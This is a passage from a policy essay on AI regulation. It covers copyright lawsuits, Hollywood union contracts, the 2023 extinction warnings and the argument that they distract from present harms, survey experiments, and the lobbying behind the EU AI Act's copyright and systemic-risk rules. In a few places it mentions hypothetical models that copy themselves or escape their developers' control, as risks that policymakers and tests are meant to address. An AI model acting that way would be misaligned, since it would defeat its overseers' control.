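The suits and the strikes protected different people. When a studio hires a screenwriter, American law normally treats the script as a "work made for hire," which makes the studio its legal author and owner. If an AI developer copies the script from a pirate site, only the studio can sue, and it may choose not to. If it wins damages or settles, copyright law gives the writer no share. Because the studios owned the scripts, the WGA had to ask them to act, and in December 2024 it wrote to the heads of seven studios urging them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work.

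The studio may instead license the script to the developer. Under the guild's 2023 contract, the writer had only the argument the guild had reserved. The 2026 contract requires the studio to give the guild written notice of any license to train a commercial AI system, including what writers will receive. By the guild's own summary, however, the contract does not require the studio to pay writers anything.

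A screenwriter is in a much better position if the studio asks a chatbot for a sequel and hires her to fix it. She can demand to know where the draft came from and collect a first writer's fee. If she works in television, minimum staffing, an older kind of protection, may matter more. The 2023 contract requires at least five writers for a series of seven to twelve episodes, unless one person writes every episode, so a studio cannot replace most of the writers with software.

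By contrast, a novelist usually owns her copyright and can sue over a copied book, but she has no union contract. She has no claim if her publisher uses a chatbot to write its next thriller.

Getty owns the pictures its staff photographers take, while hundreds of thousands of outside contributors depend on it for royalties. Getty's suit could protect those royalties, but any damages would go first to Getty, and the photographers' share would depend on their contracts.

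Workers still have reasons to support owners. If developers can train on scripts for free, studios earn no licensing revenue that a union could claim a share of. In October 2026, the WGA's western branch and other entertainment unions filed a brief supporting the Times against OpenAI, although the Times is an employer that owns most of what its staff write.

### Neither campaign addressed catastrophic risk

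None of these plaintiffs asked a court to make AI models safer, and neither union demanded safer models from the studios. The unions had little opportunity to, because AI developers were not parties to their contracts. The actors' agreement provided for meetings twice a year on the studios' use of AI, but these were confidential, and bias is the only social harm mentioned in the union's summary.

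The western branch's published selection of its AI policy work since October 2023 covers copyright, disclosure of training data and labeling of AI content, but not weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Neither the plaintiffs nor the unions campaigned against rules on these dangers, and in 2024 SAG-AFTRA supported California's bill on catastrophic risk.

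## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the charge that they distract

Three illustrators and Getty Images were already suing Stability AI when its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organized the letter.

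Over the following months, scientists and executives raised the idea that AI might cause human extinction in the US Senate, at the White House and at an international summit. Many people who studied discrimination, surveillance and working conditions objected that the warnings drew attention away from harms already occurring, and that this suited the companies building AI.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

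The signers wanted developers to spend the six months agreeing on safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused to stop. The letter also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm and ways to tell real content from synthetic. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have affected products already on the market or most AI research.

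Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signers, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture. The total later passed 30,000. Musk had incorporated his AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, which made it easy to suspect that some signers wanted time to catch up with OpenAI.

No leading developer paused. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected any to, because their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom." The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) listed what had happened since March: a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The letter may have contributed to these, but ChatGPT's popularity would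 probably have drawn legislators' attention to AI anyway.

On May 30, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named as lead signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computer science's highest award for their work on neural networks. It also named Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signers in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that nobody from Amazon or its partner Hugging Face was among them.

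The sentence did not mention a pause, a law or an agency, so an executive could sign it without giving anything up. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute circulated a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed within days. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it.

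### Altman asks for licensing

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. He proposed a federal agency that would license the development of AI above a certain capability level and could revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. These licenses would be government permission to build a model, unlike the copyright licenses that authors wanted to sell. He suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and having independent auditors check the results. He also said that the rules should not burden small companies and open-source projects working below that level.

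Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, supported creating one, but Congress never did. When Altman returned to the Senate two years later, he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead.

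The White House chose weaker measures than licensing. In July 2023 seven companies promised President Biden, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release. In October Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted governments, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." Several governments and leading developers also reached a non-binding agreement that public bodies should test new models before release. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute to do this testing, and the United States announced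 its own.

Three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, such as misuse and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organizers had written at the outset that they did not mean to minimize bias or automation, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle them better. Shortly before the summit, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and academics wrote to Sunak to complain that he was holding it behind closed doors and had pushed aside the workers and communities most affected by AI.

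### The case that extinction talk serves the companies

The critics' complaint combines several claims, which people often make separately:

1. Politicians, journalists and donors have limited time and money. What they spend on extinction they cannot spend on biased software, surveillance or misinformation.
2. Warnings of extinction flatter the companies. A product that might end humanity must be very powerful, which is also what investors want to hear.
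3. Legislators who fear a danger that few people understand turn to the people who build the technology, so executives get a seat at the table.
4. The executives then steer legislators toward voluntary promises, or toward rules that only a large company can afford to meet.

*Nature*'s editors argued in June 2023 that "doomsday" talk encourages nations to race each other, attracts investment and lets a narrow group of technologists dominate the discussion, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google had forced out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models, doubted the sincerity of people who put money into AI companies and then warned about AI. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League,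 said the warnings diverted regulators. A House of Lords committee took a milder position in 2024. It called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but it did not rule out a catastrophe, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, said in October 2023 that large companies were using the fear of extinction to promote licensing that would crush their open-source competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to capture the regulators.

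Several people who made these arguments also had commercial interests, so if such interests discredit Altman's argument, they discredit these equally. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, both warned that speculation about the future could distract from more immediate problems. Meta gave away its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a licensing agency might have stopped it from doing so.

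### Data and labor under a safety banner

Gebru and three of her co-authors on the disputed Google paper answered the pause letter within days. They said its signers had ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. The signers did ask whether people should "automate away all the jobs," but they said nothing about who owned the training data or what the people who prepared it were paid.

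That January, Time had reported that a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that kept such material out of ChatGPT. Their work made the product safer in the everyday sense, but a safety test of the product would not reveal the conditions they worked under. Similarly, a company's model could pass every test of whether it helps people make biological weapons even if the company had paid no authors for their work.

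*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) extends this criticism from warnings to safety techniques. It draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that programmers had designed file-sharing networks partly to reduce the burden of copyright law. Yew and Judge distinguish technologies that help a company avoid an existing law from those that help it obtain a more favorable one. They put privacy tools such as encryption in the first group, and open-source releases, alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developer intends) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do) in the second.

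Leading developers publish policies promising certain precautions if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Yew and Judge think these policies make the companies look like the technical authorities and make self-governance look sufficient. The companies can then tell legislators to wait because the tests for dangerous capabilities are immature. During the debate over SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, Anthropic called the "nascency" of the science a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." Yew and Judge also argue that developers' talk of automatic alignment hides their dependence on human labor and makes it less clear who is liable when a model causes harm.

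Yew and Judge do not claim that the techniques protect no one, and Anthropic's remark may have been convenient and true. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities were new in 2024, and a law that specified a poor test in detail could have done harm. A legislature can also make voluntary tests compulsory later, with the companies' own methods as a starting point.

The same pair point out that Rodrigo Ochigame made nearly the same charge against "ethical AI" in 2019. Ochigame argued that technology companies embraced research on bias and fairness after the scandals of 2018 because they preferred voluntary principles to strict rules. Companies can evidently use concern about present harms to their advantage too.

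### Replies to the critics

Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into premises and test them. For each effect that critics attribute to extinction talk, they ask whether the effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than fear of extinction does. They accept that AI executives are prominent in policy debates, but so have executives in other industries been, usually while playing down their products' dangers, as tobacco companies did. They doubt that AI companies consistently steer discussion toward the future, since immediate scandals hurt the companies' brands. In February 2024, for example, Google withdrew part of its image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.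 As for politicians, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047.

They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but that some distraction is possible. For instance, someone worried about bias might want developers to spend money cleaning the training data, which someone worried about loss of control might think useless.

Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute. His affiliation does not refute the paper, but the paper's standard of proof is uneven. It requires critics to show that extinction talk caused each effect, yet it treats a few bills and a corporate apology as evidence that no distraction occurred.

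Companies' lobbying is better evidence because it distinguishes between two versions of the capture theory. Large developers should have supported strict rules when legislators drafted them if, as Ng argued, they wanted to keep out competitors, and resisted them if, as Yew and Judge argue, they prefer to govern themselves. OpenAI lobbied the EU in 2022 to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category, and it opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Altman's request for a license fits Ng's theory, but his company's lobbying and his later testimony fit Yew and Judge's much better. This also weakens the claim that executives invented the danger in order to be regulated. They may have sincerely feared it and still not wanted anyone else to set the rules.

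Other replies concern the danger itself. *Big bang, low bar*, written partly in answer to *Nature*'s editors, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people means eight million deaths on average. Critics can answer that the calculation depends entirely on the probability, and that nobody knows whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

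*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) identifies disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is as one source of the quarrel. People who think it practically impossible regard any money spent on it as taken from someone who needs it now. People who think it likely compare working only on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Both groups nevertheless distrust technology companies and support many of the same proposals for regulation. Some of the resentment has little to do with probability. Researchers on present harms complain that their rivals recruit more students and place more people in influential jobs, and some of these researchers lost their own jobs after criticizing their employers.

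### What survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants were assigned at random to one of four groups. The first read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. The second read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, the third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The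 third experiment measured all three.

Readers of the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. They also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could have been due to chance. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

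The second experiment did find some evidence of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The third experiment found no such drop, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of a random selection. The distraction effect on readers is therefore probably small or absent.

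However, the participants read five headlines once and answered immediately afterward. They could also rate one risk higher without rating another lower, whereas a legislator who can schedule only one hearing has to choose between risks. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

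Worry may not lead to action, and Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, looked at action directly. In a randomized trial that it published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing they then were to do something about them. Environmental harms came first on the lab's index:

| Harm from AI | Willingness to act (index) |
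|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that were already happening or that threatened someone they felt responsible for.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and also found extinction to be the least effective subject in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the most effective subjects. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about their own death and find exponential change hard to imagine. An outcome that kills everyone also gives them no particular person to protect.

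The exact order of the harms probably depends on wording and on the news. The British participants expressed more concern for children in their comments during the week when users of the chatbot Grok were making sexualized images of real people. Social Change Lab had warned in its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where researchers apply for grants, that messages that work in an experiment may fail in a campaign.

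People can also agree with a warning without being moved to act. Pollsters at Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of the public agreed with the extinction statement and 26 percent disagreed. According to *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 36 percent of those who disagreed said that other problems mattered more, and they often mentioned climate change. These people were comparing the risk of extinction from AI with problems outside AI.

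If extinction is the least effective subject for a petition, it is unlikely to be taking many signatures from campaigns about jobs. But that would also mean catastrophic-risk governance has little popular support of its own. People who sign a petition because of a data center's water use may want a smaller data center and have no opinion on how the company using it tests its models.

### Legislators' time, donors' money and the press

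*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's survey result as evidence about individuals, but notes that it does not show how institutions divide their funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Few data are available on this, and most are from 2023.

American politicians kept addressing other AI issues after the extinction warnings. Biden's executive order also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and Buolamwini praised it as comprehensive. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, elections, workers' rights and the labeling of AI content. In September Senator Chuck Schumer invited Musk, Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to a closed meeting on AI. He also invited the president of the Writers Guild's western branch, whose members were on strike, and Deborah Raji, a researcher who had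 complained that science-fiction stories distracted from problems people could solve.

The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics, since catastrophic risk took up most of the agenda. The British government had also put public money toward this risk, setting aside £100 million for the task force that became the AI Safety Institute.

Private donors kept funding the groups working on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also increased its annual funding for Gebru's institute. That November, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's effects on the public. But foundations plan grants many months ahead, so a change of priorities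 in the spring might not have appeared by then, and no one can know what they would have given without the warnings.

Google searches are the nearest substitute for a measure of press attention, though they reflect readers' curiosity more than editors' choices. Searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright were all higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. But in search data since January 2022, after accounting for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk corresponded to a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of about 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Lawsuits and strikes also affected these searches, so the figures are weak evidence of cause and effect, but they are consistent with extinction competing for attention more with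 copyright than with discrimination.

Legislators may also respond to extinction warnings differently from the public. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. ControlAI, another group that warns of extinction, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures, with a team of three. If the extinction argument can win over that many politicians while drawing few voters to protests, experiments on the public will underestimate its influence on Parliament's agenda.

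## How copyright and systemic risk entered the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The EU was already negotiating a law on AI when the extinction warnings of 2023 appeared. Three institutions had to agree on the text: the European Commission, which drafts EU laws; the Council, where the member states' governments meet; and the elected European Parliament. The Commission's draft of April 2021 did not address duties for developers of general-purpose models or copyright in training data. The law that Parliament approved in March 2024 covered both. For a few weeks in late 2023, authors and safety advocates defended the same part of the text against the governments of France, Germany and Italy.

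### A law about uses

The Commission modeled its draft on EU product-safety law, which makes manufacturers check that their goods meet set requirements before selling them. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing counted as high-risk and had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Most other systems faced few rules or none.

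This scheme fits language models poorly because they have no single purpose. The developer would have had no duties until somebody built the model into a product such as a recruiting tool, and then the duties would have fallen mainly on whoever sold the tool.

In a peer-reviewed study, *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analyzed 505 answers that companies, unions, campaign groups and research institutes sent in 2020, when the Commission asked for outside views before drafting the Act. Every type of group supported some mandatory rules. Businesses worried less about AI's downsides than the others did and wanted laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. That fits the events of 2023, when the countries with the most promising developers led the resistance. But the study doesn't measure whether groups got what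 they wanted, and the answers predate ChatGPT by more than two years.

France drafted the first rules for general-purpose AI while it held the Council's rotating presidency in the first half of 2022. In May it circulated a text that covered even open-source systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The Council of the EU (2022) announced its common position on December 6, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under that position, some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that could become part of a high-risk product, but only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and specified how the requirements would apply.

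BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, objected even to this, complaining that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach." Copyright had not yet come up. The law firm Freshfields quotes the Commission's position, which was that it would "keep following closely" the effects of AI on the cultural sector.

### Parliament's Article 28b

ChatGPT's popularity changed the debate in Parliament. In March 2023 the two members leading the work, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all." Parliament settled on separate rules for "foundation models," a term from Stanford University for models that are trained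 on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models.

Parliament adopted its amendments on June 14, 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The new Article 28b in the text of the European Parliament would have required the provider of any foundation model, open-source ones included, to do several things before release:

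- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law
- check its data sources for suitability and bias
- test the model for predictability, cybersecurity and "corrigibility," meaning how readily people can correct it, with independent experts taking part
- reduce energy use and make it measurable
- document the model, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

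Providers of generative models also had to disclose that content was machine-generated, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish "a sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law." This last duty, the one clause for authors, was in an article mostly about risk, so deleting the article would also remove the duty.

### What the companies asked for

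Much of what is known about the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against business influence on EU law. It obtained company papers through freedom-of-information requests to the Swedish government and described them in *Byte by byte*, published while the talks were still going on.

Three companies opposed the copyright summary. Microsoft called it "disproportionate and burdensome," and Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement." Meta thought the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright."

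The complaint about difficulty had some merit. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a text, and the EU keeps no register of protected works, so a developer that has scraped billions of pages cannot easily separate the protected ones from the rest. Meta could also point out that the EU's 2019 copyright directive already let rightsholders opt out of text and data mining. But an author will find it hard to enforce an opt-out if she cannot find out whether a developer used her book. All three companies were also facing copyright suits, in which a public summary might serve as evidence against them.

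Technology companies also wanted changes to the risk duties. Microsoft asked governments to exempt models that a company had not put on the market and to delete the references to independent experts. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses. The US government suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. Meta sent governments a 134-page table showing the three EU institutions' texts side by side, with a fourth column for its own wording. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2023 that his company might leave the EU if it could not comply, then took it back.

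### Counting the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that commissioners and their close advisers reported in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations (including ten with Google), 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or a research institute.

Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI. Two-thirds of them (185) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56 percent in 2019–2022. Members registered the most meetings, 67, in March 2023, when Benifei and Tudorache made their proposal.

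The parliamentary figures come from 51,846 published meetings, covering all years, that a project called Parltrack copied on October 12, 2023. The campaigners selected the ones whose title or related-file field mentioned artificial intelligence in any language. They then used public information to classify the lobbyists by type, leaving the type blank if they found none. The method misses meetings with vague titles and meetings that nobody registered. Until that autumn, only members with a formal role on a bill had to publish their meetings.

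Corporate Europe Observatory's statements of late 2023, including *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, put the share of senior Commission officials' meetings that were with industry at 86 percent. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gave 78 percent for 2023, without a new count or an explanation. The most likely reason is that the earlier figure covered only part of the year, since Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* introduced these figures with the words "so far this year." If so, thirty more meetings by the end of December, half of them with business, would bring the share down to 78 percent. The group may also have changed its categories, since it wrote of "the industry" in December and of "corporate interests" in March.

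Both figures show very unequal access, but neither shows how many people lobbied against regulation. A record label asking for stricter disclosure of training data would count as industry, and a publishers' federation would count as a trade association. Access also does not guarantee success, but by the autumn of 2023 business had the support of several large governments.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

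Those governments had European companies in mind. Former Google and Meta researchers founded the Paris developer Mistral AI in the spring of 2023, and it raised €105 million within about four weeks. The German developer Aleph Alpha announced $500 million in funding that autumn. Both companies told politicians that the Act would prevent Europe from having its own alternative to ChatGPT.

Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, helped Mistral most in this campaign. In office he had said "we need more regulation," even if that made European rules differ from American ones. He later testified under oath to a committee of the Assemblée nationale that he had cofounded Mistral. In June 2023 he helped organize an open letter in which executives of 150 European companies warned that Parliament's text would impose disproportionate costs on developers. He wrote that the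 text's rules on foundation models amounted to a ban on European language models. That summer Mistral opened a Brussels office and put him in charge of relations with the EU.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that France's ethics authority had forbidden O to lobby his former colleagues in government, and that French senators criticized him for a conflict of interest. In the Senate, one of them, Catherine Morin-Desailly, accused him and Mistral of trying to weaken the Act, according to PYMNTS. Representatives of Mistral and another start-up, Dust, had also dined with President Macron. Dust's founder wrote afterward that he had, for the first time in his life, said something one week and heard the head of state announce a policy based on it the next. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Macron as lobbying openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral.

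Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's summer retreat. In papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, the company insisted that the AI Act should regulate applications of AI and not the models themselves. The German government soon took the same view.

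The American companies benefited without having to lobby much themselves. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that many people involved in negotiating the Act had noticed Microsoft's and Google's lobbying fade toward the end, while Mistral made the case for them. In February 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest €15 million in Mistral and distribute its models. Microsoft's president said the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work," so Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concluded that Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the Act. Some Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The overlap in dates does not prove that it was, since Mistral had its own reasons to oppose costly rules.

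The prediction that lighter rules would produce several European champions did not come true. By January 2025, well-financed developers in Germany and Britain had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral as the only serious European contender, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025). The risk rules can hardly have caused this, since they did not apply until August 2025.

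### The block and the writers' letter

The last stage of an EU law is the trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. By October 24, 2023, the negotiators had agreed in outline on a tiered approach. Providers of foundation models would have to show that they followed EU copyright law and let rightsholders opt out. Those with "very capable" models, about ten companies by one estimate, would also have to reduce risks and undergo independent audits.

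On November 10 the French, German and Italian governments rejected binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. Four days later the European Writers' Council, a federation of 49 organizations representing 220,000 writers and translators, protested in *Urgent* (2023). It asked the governments to return to the consensus "already reached in October" and warned that otherwise "the whole AI Act is at risk."

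The writers argued mainly about property. They objected to sacrificing authors' rights for "AI start-ups" and called this a transfer of value without legal or moral justification. They also mentioned disinformation, identity theft and deceptive images, but not weapons or loss of control. However, the October package they wanted restored included the audits for the most capable models.

On November 18, 2023, Italy, France and Germany set out their position in an informal paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct." Each developer would publish a model card, a short document describing a model's size, intended use, limits and test results. An AI governance body could check the cards, but there would be no sanctions at first. Later, developers could face sanctions only for repeated breaches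 they had not corrected. The three governments opposed any separate tier for the strongest models.

They reasoned that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself." Microsoft had told the Commission much the same in March. The argument makes sense for a biased hiring tool, because the employer can test it on real applicants. It is weaker when someone uses a chatbot directly to plan a cyberattack, since there is no company between the developer and the user to regulate. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) added that the proposal would shift compliance costs from a few wealthy developers to thousands of small firms and public agencies that build on their models.

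The governments' paper does not mention copyright, and the governments were evidently not targeting authors. But removing the rules on foundation models from the law would also have removed the requirement to summarize training data.

Scientists and safety campaigners joined the protest later in the month. In a letter to Macron, Scholz and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, experts warned that companies left to regulate themselves might put profit before public safety. Davies reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that ControlAI had published a poll in which more than two-thirds of respondents in four large EU countries supported regulating foundation models. Benifei said Parliament did not want to postpone the rules, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

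### What the final Act requires

The negotiators reached a deal on December 8 after about 36 hours of talks, and Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The text divides the duties on models between two main articles.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, following an official template. They must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source license are exempt from these last two duties unless the model has systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

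The risk duties apply only to models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their providers must:

1. evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
2. assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
3. report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
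4. protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers

The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to health, security or fundamental rights. Its recitals, the explanatory passages at the front, mention chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and models that copy themselves, as well as discrimination and disinformation. They cover both of the meanings of safety that critics disagreed over in 2023.

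The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out the test for which models count as posing systemic risk. Lawmakers needed a measure that developers could check early, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication).

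Engineers estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the result is 6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Doubling the training data to 20 trillion tokens raises the result to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

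A developer has to notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the computation threshold or learning that a model will meet it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. The duty can therefore begin before release. The developer may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it.

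Computation is a crude measure of danger, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. The legislators knew this and let the European Commission adjust the threshold for systemic risk. According to its page *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission is reviewing that threshold and counts language models as general-purpose from 10^23 operations, so the copyright duties begin at a hundredth of the computation that triggers the systemic-risk duties.

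The changes since Parliament's version of June 2023 went in opposite directions for the two groups:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess risks | All foundation models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Independent experts | Take part in assessing and testing models | Not mentioned in Article 55 |
| Training-data summary | Copyrighted material, generative models only | All training content, every general-purpose model |
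| Copyright policy | None | Every general-purpose model |
| Energy | Reduce use and make it measurable | Document known or estimated use |

Corporate Europe Observatory considered the result a major victory for the technology companies. It pointed out that most of the obligations Parliament had proposed were gone, including the checks on fundamental rights, and that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us," and Andrulis thought it was fine.

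GESAC, which represents 32 authors' societies with more than a million members, welcomed the copyright and transparency rules in *EU policymakers reach agreement on the AI Act* (2023), but cautioned that their benefit depended on how the Commission put them into practice. The details of the rules went into a template and a Code of Practice in 2025.

### Transparency for whom

Some supporters of openness disliked how copyright had taken over the discussion of training data, including Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the licenses that let people share their work freely. Creative Commons and the European association Communia wrote in their *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), issued before the October trilogue, that copyright is "not the only prism" for judging transparency. They wanted developers to disclose training data whether or not anyone owned it.

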